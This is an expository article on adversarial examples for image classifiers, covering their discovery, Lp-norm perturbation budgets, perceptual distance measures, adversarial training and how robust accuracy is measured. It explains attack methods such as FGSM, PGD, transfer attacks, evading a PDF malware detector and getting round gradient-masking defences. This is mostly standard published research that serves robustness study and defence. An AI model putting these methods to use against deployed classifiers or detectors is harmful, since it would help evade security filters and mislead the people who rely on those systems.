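# Adversarial examples as a test of model robustness

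## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known examples, a change too faint for a person to notice makes a model confidently mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in speech recognition, text classification and chatbots. In deep networks, researchers first studied it closely in image classifiers, where it is also easiest to compare a model with human perception.

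### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is a list of 784 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Programmers usually divide these values by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Two images that differ a little at every pixel are then nearby points.

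Most experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits at the 784-number size just described. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, with 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, with a thousand categories in its standard contest version. Classifiers usually receive its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

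A classifier is a function that turns such a list into a list of scores, one per category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Most networks rescale the scores to add up to 100%, and people call the highest rescaled score the model's confidence, although predictions made with 90% confidence are not necessarily right 90% of the time. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a quantity that is high when the correct category gets a low score.

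The gradient makes both training and attacks practical. In an attack, the network's weights stay fixed, and the gradient lists how much the loss would rise for a slight increase in each pixel value of an image. Together, these values give the direction in image space in which the loss rises fastest. A computer can calculate them all in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation but keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

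### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly, picked a different category for each, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that category. With $x$ for the image, $r$ for the change and $l$ for the chosen category, the problem is to minimise the length of $r$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, with every value of $x+r$ still between 0 and 1. This is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a standard gradient-based optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, the search found a misclassified image that a viewer could hardly tell from the original. One of the networks, AlexNet trained on ImageNet, labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the scale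 from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255.

Random noise is much less harmful than these changes. On MNIST, the team added noise so heavy that a person could barely read the digits, and about half of the classifications were still correct. The search found changes roughly sixteen times smaller that left none correct. The classifiers are therefore vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which random sampling almost never hits, so a test with random noise will not reveal the weakness.

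They also found that an image made to fool one network often fools another, though the abstract states this a bit more strongly than the results support. When they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, the smallest changes that always fooled one network fooled the other 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise, a gap that is hard to explain as an accident of one training run.

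Working in computer security, Biggio, Corona and colleagues reported similar findings the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they posted online in 2017. Their main case was a detector of malicious PDF files that worked by counting keywords. An attacker cannot easily remove content from a PDF without breaking it, but adding content is easy, so they let the search only increase the counts. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. Small neural networks looked much safer at first because their gradient was close to zero far from the decision boundary, which stalled the search. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones allowed the search to continue. For illustration, they also altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it a "7".

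### The panda

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They started with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007, depending on the sign of the loss gradient for that number. The new image looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Both confidence figures are from the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.)

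The change is about one step on the 8-bit scale that ordinary image files use to store brightness. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, says it is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. The network therefore labels the picture a gibbon only when it receives the finer-grained numbers directly. A perturbation of several steps would survive in an 8-bit file.

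Some later papers, including one by Mangal and colleagues, wrongly credit the panda example to the 2013 paper, whose altered AlexNet pictures are all classified as ostriches. The mistake is understandable because Szegedy is an author of both that paper and the one that introduced the panda.

### A broad and a restricted definition

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition requires no original image and sets no limit on the change. It therefore covers the doctored PDFs, as well as a perturbation in *Targeted Nonlinear Adversarial Perturbations in Images and Videos* (2018) that worked mainly by visibly changing a sports car from bright red to a flatter orange.

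The restricted definition starts from an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly. It fixes a way of measuring the size of a change and a maximum size ε, the budget. An adversarial example is then any image within ε of $x$ to which the model gives a different label. For the panda, the measure is the largest change to any single number and the budget is 0.007. Researchers call the full statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model, the threat model. Mangal and colleagues define the matching virtue, local robustness, like this: a model $F$ is ε-locally robust at $x$ if

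$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x')=F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

That formula does not include the correct label of $x'$. A model that violates it gives $x$ and $x'$ different labels, and whether that is a mistake depends on a further premise, that every image within the budget has the same correct label as $x$. Szegedy and colleagues state this premise explicitly, writing that a small perturbation cannot change what object an image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues give a good argument for it when the budget is very small. An 8-bit file already discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to them.

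But the same paper uses a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the whole range, where the argument from precision doesn't help. It justifies that budget by noting that MNIST digits are practically black and white and that people still read the altered ones without difficulty. This claim about human readers is very plausible for digits, but it needs to be justified again for each dataset and each budget. The PDF case needs no such claim, because a file that keeps its working exploit stays malicious however many keywords the attacker adds. In the digit attack by Biggio and colleagues, nothing guaranteed that the altered image still belonged to its original class. When they added the term that pulls towards the other class, the "3" ended up looking like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, so it is no longer obvious that a classifier which reads it as a "7" is wrong.

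### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The ostrich search was a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. The panda attack was untargeted. It raised the loss for "panda" without aiming for "gibbon" or any other particular label. (*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of ten years of such work, calls the two kinds "error-specific" and "error-generic".) Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold, so a model can look much more robust if its designers report only targeted attacks.

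Both attacks were white-box attacks, meaning they used full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. An attacker without that knowledge can still rely on transfer, in which a perturbation made against one model also affects another. The attacker trains a stand-in model, attacks it, and sends the result to the real target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF detectors, using a stand-in trained on only 100 files that the target had labelled. Without the extra term, this attack evaded detection only slightly less often than the attack with full knowledge. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer with large models and a large dataset. They also asked the harder question of whether a targeted example makes the second model produce the chosen wrong label or merely causes some error.

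### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the inputs that cause the failures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

In the formula, the inner maximization finds the perturbation in the allowed set $S$ that makes the loss $L$ largest for an image $x$ with label $y$. The expectation averages that worst-case loss over the data. The outer minimization then finds the weights θ that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ allows no change to the image. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

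Szegedy and colleagues added a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples to the training data for a small MNIST network. They mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits, and they got it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the clean and perturbed versions of each image with equal weight. This reduced an MNIST network's error rate on images from their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped (86.2%), which fits the earlier finding that random perturbations are mostly harmless.

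A one-step attack approximates the inner maximum poorly. Mądry and colleagues used many small gradient steps instead, and their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of MNIST images and 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attacks they ran. Against attacks transferred from other models, the figures were above 95% and 64%. All four are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images a model classifies correctly under every attack tried. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. If we could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small value would guarantee that no allowed perturbation causes a large loss, but a search gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

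The formula also assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. The loss compares the model's prediction on $x+\delta$ with $y$, the label of the original image, and nobody checks whether $y$ still fits the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues liken adversarial training to requesting labels for new images, except that each label is copied from a nearby image instead of coming from a human labeller. If the budget is large enough to include perturbations that change the correct label, adversarial training teaches the model to ignore that change.

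### Three uses of the test

People use adversarial examples to assess a model's security, to diagnose what it has learned, and to compare it with human vision. The same result can be very useful for one of these purposes and of little use for another.

Security depends on what a real attacker could do. Spammers and malware authors profit when a filter fails, and they adapt to it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sets a fair minimum standard: anyone who studies a set of attack rules on security grounds should be able to name at least one plausible situation in which an attacker would follow them. The panda example does poorly by this standard because an attacker would have to feed numbers directly into the network. According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers quickly show that most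 papers proposing defences are incorrect.

Adversarial examples can help diagnose a model's flaws even when no attacker is involved. A model that had learned what pandas look like should presumably still recognize the panda after a change of 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues compare classifiers that fail this way to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on naturally occurring images. Mangal and colleagues use "conceptual soundness" to mean that a model relies on features people would accept as reasons for its answer, and they hold that robustness is necessary for it. But passing a robustness test does not establish conceptual soundness, because a model that passes within a small perturbation budget may still rely on the wrong features everywhere else.

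Goodfellow argues that it must be possible to classify adversarial examples correctly, since people are not confused by them. He reasons that if brains made the same kind of mistake as networks, examples that transfer across many networks would be optical illusions for people too. The argument is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because the network is tested on a perturbation computed from its own gradients. As Goodfellow grants, nobody can compute the gradients of a brain, so people are tested only on perturbations made for another target. Networks also do much better on perturbations made for a different target.

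## How a small perturbation is defined

The restricted definition of an adversarial example leaves two things open: how to measure the size of a change, and how large a change to allow. For the first, researchers almost always use an Lp norm. Take an image with $d$ numbers and write $r_i$ for the change to the $i$-th of them. The Lp norm of the whole change is

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

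The higher $p$ is, the more the largest changes dominate the sum. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists three versions that researchers use, L0, L2 and L∞. *IWA* (2021), which introduces a white-box attack, also uses L1. L0 and L∞ are limiting cases that are easier to define directly. L0 is the number of values that change at all, and L∞ is the size of the largest single change.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, with values 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and an attacker raises the first by 0.3 and lowers the third by 0.4.

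| Norm | Formula | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries with $r_i \neq 0$ | 2 |
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert r_i \rvert$ | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$ | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L∞ | $\max_i \lvert r_i \rvert$ | 0.4 |

Now suppose the attacker moves all four pixels by 0.25 instead. The L2 length is again 0.5, but L0 goes up to 4 and L1 to 1.0, while L∞ falls to 0.25. Which of the two changes is smaller therefore depends on the norm. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves its L0 value as it was.)

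The images within ε of the original form a norm ball. Under L∞ the ball is a box, because each number in the image can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. Under L2, a larger change to one number leaves less room to change the others.

### Converting between norms

A budget in one norm implies a limit in the others. If no number changes by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², the $d$ squares add up to at most $d\varepsilon^2$, and the L2 length is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An attacker reaches this limit by moving every number by the full ε, as the panda attack did. For the L∞ budgets that most papers use, the limits are:

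| Dataset | Numbers per image ($d$) | L∞ budget | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

L2 lengths are hard to compare between images of different sizes. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a perturbation on ImageNet can be 3.5 times as long as one on CIFAR-10 even though it changes each value by only half as much.

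An L2 limit large enough to cover an L∞ box also allows perturbations outside the box. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit of 1.74 covers every perturbation that changes each number in the image by at most 8/255. It also allows one pixel to change from pure black to pure white, which changes three numbers by 1 each and has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the whole chain of inequalities:

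$$\|r\|_\infty \le \|r\|_2 \le \|r\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_2 \le d\,\|r\|_\infty.$$

A model that withstands every L∞ change of size ε also withstands every L2 and L1 change of size ε, but this guarantee covers only very small L2 and L1 changes. For example, perfect robustness at 8/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10 guarantees robustness to L2 changes of length 0.031, but not to most L2 changes of length 1.74.

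One paper calls the choice of norm and of the perturbation budget ε "somewhat arbitrary" and recommends plotting a model's error against every budget instead of reporting it at one. For a linear classifier, switching norms only stretches or compresses this curve, but with a curved decision boundary the shape can change too. In one of the paper's examples, the boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a budget of 1, while the L1 and L∞ curves rise in steps. The same model's loss of robustness can therefore look abrupt or gradual depending on the norm.

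### Where the customary budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the precision of 8-bit files to justify choosing L∞. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because for a human observer the size of a perturbation also depends on how many pixels change. Precision also can't justify a budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel change by eight of the steps an 8-bit file can record. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their networks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.3 on MNIST. Later papers kept these numbers, which makes their scores comparable. On ImageNet, 4/255 has become the usual choice.

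Sen, Zhu and colleagues, who ran a behavioural study of what people can see, say that the popular definitions of imperceptibility rest largely on mathematical convenience. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, call 8/255 a well established standard for imperceptible attacks on CIFAR-10, but the two papers they cite for it are about attacks and model robustness rather than human perception.

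A better argument for L∞ is that it can allow a lot of noise without also letting an attacker swap one digit for another. Goodfellow (2018), in slides reprinted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for close pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in L1 was a 7 and a 9. They are 3.21 apart in L2, while the usual L∞ budget permits noise with an L2 size of up to 8.4, so an L2 budget that allowed the same amount of noise would also allow the swap. In L∞ they are 0.996 apart, nearly the maximum. Under L0, L1 and L2, a noisy copy of a digit can be further from the original than a digit of another class is. L∞ avoids this by allowing a lot of faint noise and forbidding the few large changes that redraw a stroke. However, the fact that the 9 falls outside the L∞ budget does not show that every image within the budget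 is still a 7, and Goodfellow grants that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

### Three reasons for a bound

Researchers have limited perturbations to keep the change invisible to people, to keep the right answer the same, or to match what a real attacker could do. Mangal and colleagues give invisibility as the original motive. A very faint change to a photograph generally meets both of the first two aims, but with larger limits, or in other tasks, a perturbation can meet one aim without meeting the others.

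On MNIST, a perturbation of 0.3 can turn a black background visibly grey and leave the digit legible. A perturbation too small to see can also change the correct answer. For example, if a classifier has to detect messages hidden in the lowest-order bits of an image file, overwriting those bits can change the correct answer from yes to no, though it changes each pixel value by at most 1/255.

A real attacker's limits are different again. No norm ball describes the PDF attacker, for instance, who could add content but hardly remove any. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions attacks that use fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which don't need to be faint. According to Mangal and colleagues, critics find the norm-bounded attacker too weak because real attackers don't have to stay inside the ball, but also too strong because changing every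 number at will requires complete control over the input.

Whether a model has made a mistake depends on the correct label, not on whether the perturbation is visible. A model that misreads a digit behind visible grey noise has made a mistake if the digit is still legible, and the mistake would be no worse if the noise were invisible. Invisibility has mostly been useful as easily obtained evidence about labels, because viewers who cannot tell two images apart will give both the same label. This means nobody has to label the altered image, but only if the norm used to measure the perturbation tracks what people see.

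### How well norms track what people see

A norm measures the size of a perturbation without regard to the image it is added to. Göpfert and colleagues point out that a person's ability to detect a perturbation depends on where it appears in the image, so no norm can reproduce human perceptual distance exactly. For example, noise that stands out in a clear sky may be invisible in foliage.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ask whether images that look alike are always close under an Lp norm, and whether images that are close under the norm always look alike.

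Shifting or rotating an image slightly can change its pixel values a lot while leaving it looking much the same. Take a 32-by-32 colour image whose left half is black and whose right half is white, and move it one pixel to the right, filling the gap with black. One column of 32 pixels changes from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 numbers change by 1 each. The L2 length of the change is 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 in the table above, and the L∞ change is the largest possible. Photographs behave in much the same way wherever they have sharp edges. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10-sized pictures that small shifts and rotations had turned into adversarial examples, a dog that a network took for a cat and a horse that it took for a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers had changed, the L2 length was at least 15.83 and the L∞ change was at least 0.87,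 although the pictures looked much the same. This matters in practice because models hardened against L∞ perturbations still fail on small shifts and rotations, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* notes.

For the second part they ran three online studies with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images, all of the same kind. The images were either unaltered, altered to fool a network while still looking right to people, or altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. The networks were two of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models. For the L0 study, a team member redrew MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two, a program searched for perturbations of a fixed size, steering them towards or away from looking like the original.

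| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy against the original labels. The L0 result is the most striking, because people were also confident in their answers, rating them 4.19 out of 5 on average for the redrawn digits, but it is less informative than the L2 result. It is hardly surprising that someone with a photo editor can turn one digit into another by changing a few dozen pixels, and the original label is then arguably no longer the right one. In the L2 test, both sets of altered images were exactly 6 away from the originals, yet accuracy differed by 32 percentage points, so we cannot tell from the length of the change alone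 whether people will recognise the picture.

The budgets were large by today's standards. An L∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and an L2 length of 6 is more than three times the 1.74 that 8/255 permits. The team found no published limit for what people fail to notice, so they chose 6 by trial. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. The study therefore does not show that 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. It also used categorisation as a stand-in for similarity. Different names for two images do show that people saw different things, but two people who both say "frog" may differ in whether they noticed any noise. The evidence bears more directly on whether perturbations change the labels people give than on whether people can see the changes.

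L1 has a related problem, in that two successful attacks with the same budget can look very different. With an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can move four of an image's 3,072 numbers across their whole range, or all of them by about a third of an 8-bit step. Attacks usually concentrate the change on a few numbers. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget, capped how far any one number could move, and ran the attacks again. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and standard model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. For one attack on an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, while the typical largest change to a number fell by 97%. The results for adversarially trained models varied more.

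Sharif and colleagues explain why adding a second norm fixes only one side of the problem. If an image must be close by both norms, the test excludes more images that look different, but it still rejects a shifted picture that either norm rejects. If closeness by either norm is enough, the test may accept the shifted picture, but it also accepts every misleading image that either norm accepts.

### Distances meant to match perception

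The oldest common alternative is the structural similarity index, SSIM. It slides a small window over both images and, at each position, compares the two patches $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Because the formula measures how the pixels in a patch vary together, it penalises noise that breaks up a pattern more than an even change in brightness. The L2 study gives some reason to think this helps. Its program used SSIM to guide the perturbations, and people did much better on the images that started from a high SSIM.

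SSIM can still score similar images low and different images high. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while a picture of one of those animals scored 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. Swapping the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gave a score of 0.95.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images by feeding both to a neural network trained to classify photographs and comparing the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. The distance is a weighted sum of the squared differences between activations. The designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Such networks respond more to edges and textures than to exact pixel values, so the LPIPS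 distance can be moderate for a change with a very large L2 length.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2020) defines a small perturbation using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Ideally, the attacker could make any change that people cannot perceive, but nobody can compute that set. The paper's neural perceptual threat model instead allows all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. A single limit can then cover faint noise, slight shifts and colour changes together. The paper reports that this set closely approximates the ideal one, and that training against it produces defences that also work on kinds of perturbation absent from training. This is an improvement over L∞ training, which often leaves a model vulnerable to perturbations outside the L∞ bound.

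LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, so it can be fooled too. One common version uses AlexNet, the design that Szegedy and colleagues got to label every photograph in a set "ostrich". LPIPS can exclude a change that nobody would notice if it moves AlexNet's activations a long way, and admit a visible change if it barely moves them. An attacker who searches inside the LPIPS ball will tend to find visible changes of this kind, because the search favours any image that the classifier gets wrong and that has a low measured distance. Mangal and colleagues argue that an adversary can fool a classifier and a learned similarity model together, which makes any mathematical guarantee that relies on the similarity model unsound. Fitting the weights to human judgements doesn't solve this, because the people judged ordinary distortions and not images optimised against the distance.

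Sen and colleagues tested pixel norms, SSIM, distances between deep-network activations, and earth mover's distance, and found a quantitative mismatch with human perception for each. Earth mover's distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other, so a one-pixel shift counts as a small change. Some of Shirian and colleagues' capped attacks had lower LPIPS scores than the uncapped versions. They rightly take this as evidence of lower measured distortion, not of invisibility.

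Researchers can also limit the transformation itself instead of the pixel distance, for instance by allowing rotations up to a certain angle and shifts up to a certain number of pixels. The set of rotated copies of an image is not a norm ball, but Mangal and colleagues observe that the angle can have its own budget. Such a budget is easy to interpret, and a person can check by eye whether a rotated image still shows the same object. However, it covers only the transformations that someone has specified.

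### Two checks from 2026

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on four models that answer questions about images. The attack changes a model's confidence in its answer but leaves the answer the same, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. To judge how visible the perturbations were, the study compared them with two harmless edits, which were saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and trimming two pixels and resizing. On LPIPS, where lower means more similar to the original, the attack averaged 0.067, the JPEG 0.006 and the crop 0.074. On SSIM, where higher means more similar, the attack averaged 0.892, the JPEG 0.967 and the crop 0.696.

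The attack's average LPIPS distance is about the same as that of a tiny crop and roughly eleven times that of high-quality JPEG compression. The crop is a generous comparison because it shifts the whole picture slightly, and SSIM is known to overreact to such shifts. Distances also vary widely between images. The largest LPIPS distance was 0.385, more than five times that of the crop, under the same budget of 8/255. The team says that the perturbation is perceptible in a minority of images on close inspection and does not claim that it is invisible. Other researchers should be similarly cautious about describing 8/255 as imperceptible.

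Kamal and colleagues used human judgment to set the perturbation limit for classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot, working from greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. Their attacker compromises a printer and adds noise to blank bubbles so that the classifier reads them as filled. The noise needs to be invisible because a voter who notices it may raise the alarm. Ballots had no customary noise limit, so they printed adversarial examples at six noise levels for each type of attack, and a panel of six election-security experts chose the "imperceivable" level by majority vote. The panel chose 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and a single pixel for L0.

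The L∞ budget of 16/255 is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, which suggests that a budget chosen for one kind of image may not suit another. The panel's L∞ and L1 budgets also allow different amounts of change. With 2,000 numbers per image, the L∞ budget allows an L1 size of up to 125, about six times the 20 that the panel accepted for the L1 attack. Part of the reason may be that L1 attacks concentrate more of their change in a few dark specks, which are easier to spot than an even haze. The panel's next L1 option after 20 was 200, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between them. Experts know what to look for, and an ordinary voter would probably notice less, but a majority vote can also approve a noise level that two of the six experts could see.

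## How worst-case robustness is measured

Once a norm and a budget settle which perturbations an attacker may use, we can count the test images that a model gets right under all of them. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the robust accuracy of a model $F$ is

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

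The term in bold is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if the model is right everywhere in the norm ball around it. With a budget of zero, the ball contains only the original image, and the formula gives clean accuracy. Larger balls also contain the original image, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

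### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can compute that minimum by checking every point. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in an 8-bit image can take up to 17 values, so the ball can contain as many as $17^{3072}$ images, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Random sampling doesn't help much either. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure.

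Researchers therefore use attacks, which are programs that search the ball for a point where the model fails. A successful attack settles the matter for that image, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong answer. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. If $A$ is the set of attacks tried and $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ returns, the figure that papers report is

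$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[F(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(F).$$

The inequality holds because the attacks test only a few points in each ball, and the minimum over those points can't be lower than the minimum over the whole ball. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value. Mangal and colleagues note that this value depends on the date of the measurement and the attacks available at the time.

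The minimum in this formula must also be taken separately for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, with no image in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can use either one succeeds on 60 images, so the correct figure is 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting image by image.

### One gradient step, then many

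The attack on the panda was the fast gradient sign method, which computes

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The program changes every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, no other L∞ perturbation of that size could raise it more.

In a deep network the loss bends, so the direction that looked best at the start may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for their training, takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

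$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here Π is the projection, which for an L∞ budget moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the box. For an L2 budget, the program follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens any overall change longer than ε to length ε. The search usually begins at a random point in the ball, and a careful tester repeats it from several starting points.

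A toy classifier with two inputs shows the difference. The original input is (0.5, 0.5) and the L∞ budget is 0.1. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the changes to the two numbers, and suppose that the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is

$$s = 2r_1+r_2-30\,r_1r_2-0.15.$$

The classifier makes a mistake when $s$ is above zero. The loss rises whenever $s$ rises, so its gradient has the same signs as the gradient of $s$, which is $(2-30r_2,\;1-30r_1)$.

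At the original input the gradient is (2, 1). Both entries are positive, so the fast gradient sign method adds 0.1 to both numbers. At (0.6, 0.6), $s$ is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.15, exactly what it was before the attack. Projected gradient descent with a step size of 0.06, starting from the original input, does better:

| Step | Gradient of $s$ | After the move | After projection | New value of $s$ |
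|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.56, 0.56) | −0.078 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.8) | (0.62, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.05 |

By the second step, the gradient's second entry has turned negative, so the attack moves the second number back to its starting value. The step pushes the first number outside the box, and the projection returns it to 0.60. The classifier now gives the wrong answer. A test that used only the one-step attack would have counted this input as robust.

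Carlini and colleagues say that the fast gradient sign method was meant to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, and that nobody should use it as the only test of robustness. They report that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million. To check whether an attack has used enough steps, they suggest doubling the number and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images.

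### Gradient masking

Both attacks fail if the model's gradients are useless, which can happen even when the model isn't robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. The flat gradients that stalled Biggio and colleagues' search were an early case.

One can easily produce this effect on purpose by rounding each input number to the nearest tenth before passing it to a fragile network. A very small change to a number almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then returns the original image unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. But the network is just as fragile as before, and larger changes within the budget can still push numbers to the next tenth.

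An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by applying it when computing the model's answer but treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This works for many kinds of preprocessing whose output stays close to the input. If the defence instead adds randomness, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws. Masking can also arise by accident. A network trained against a one-step attack may learn a misleading gradient at each training image, which defeats that attack but leaves the network vulnerable to other perturbations in the ball.

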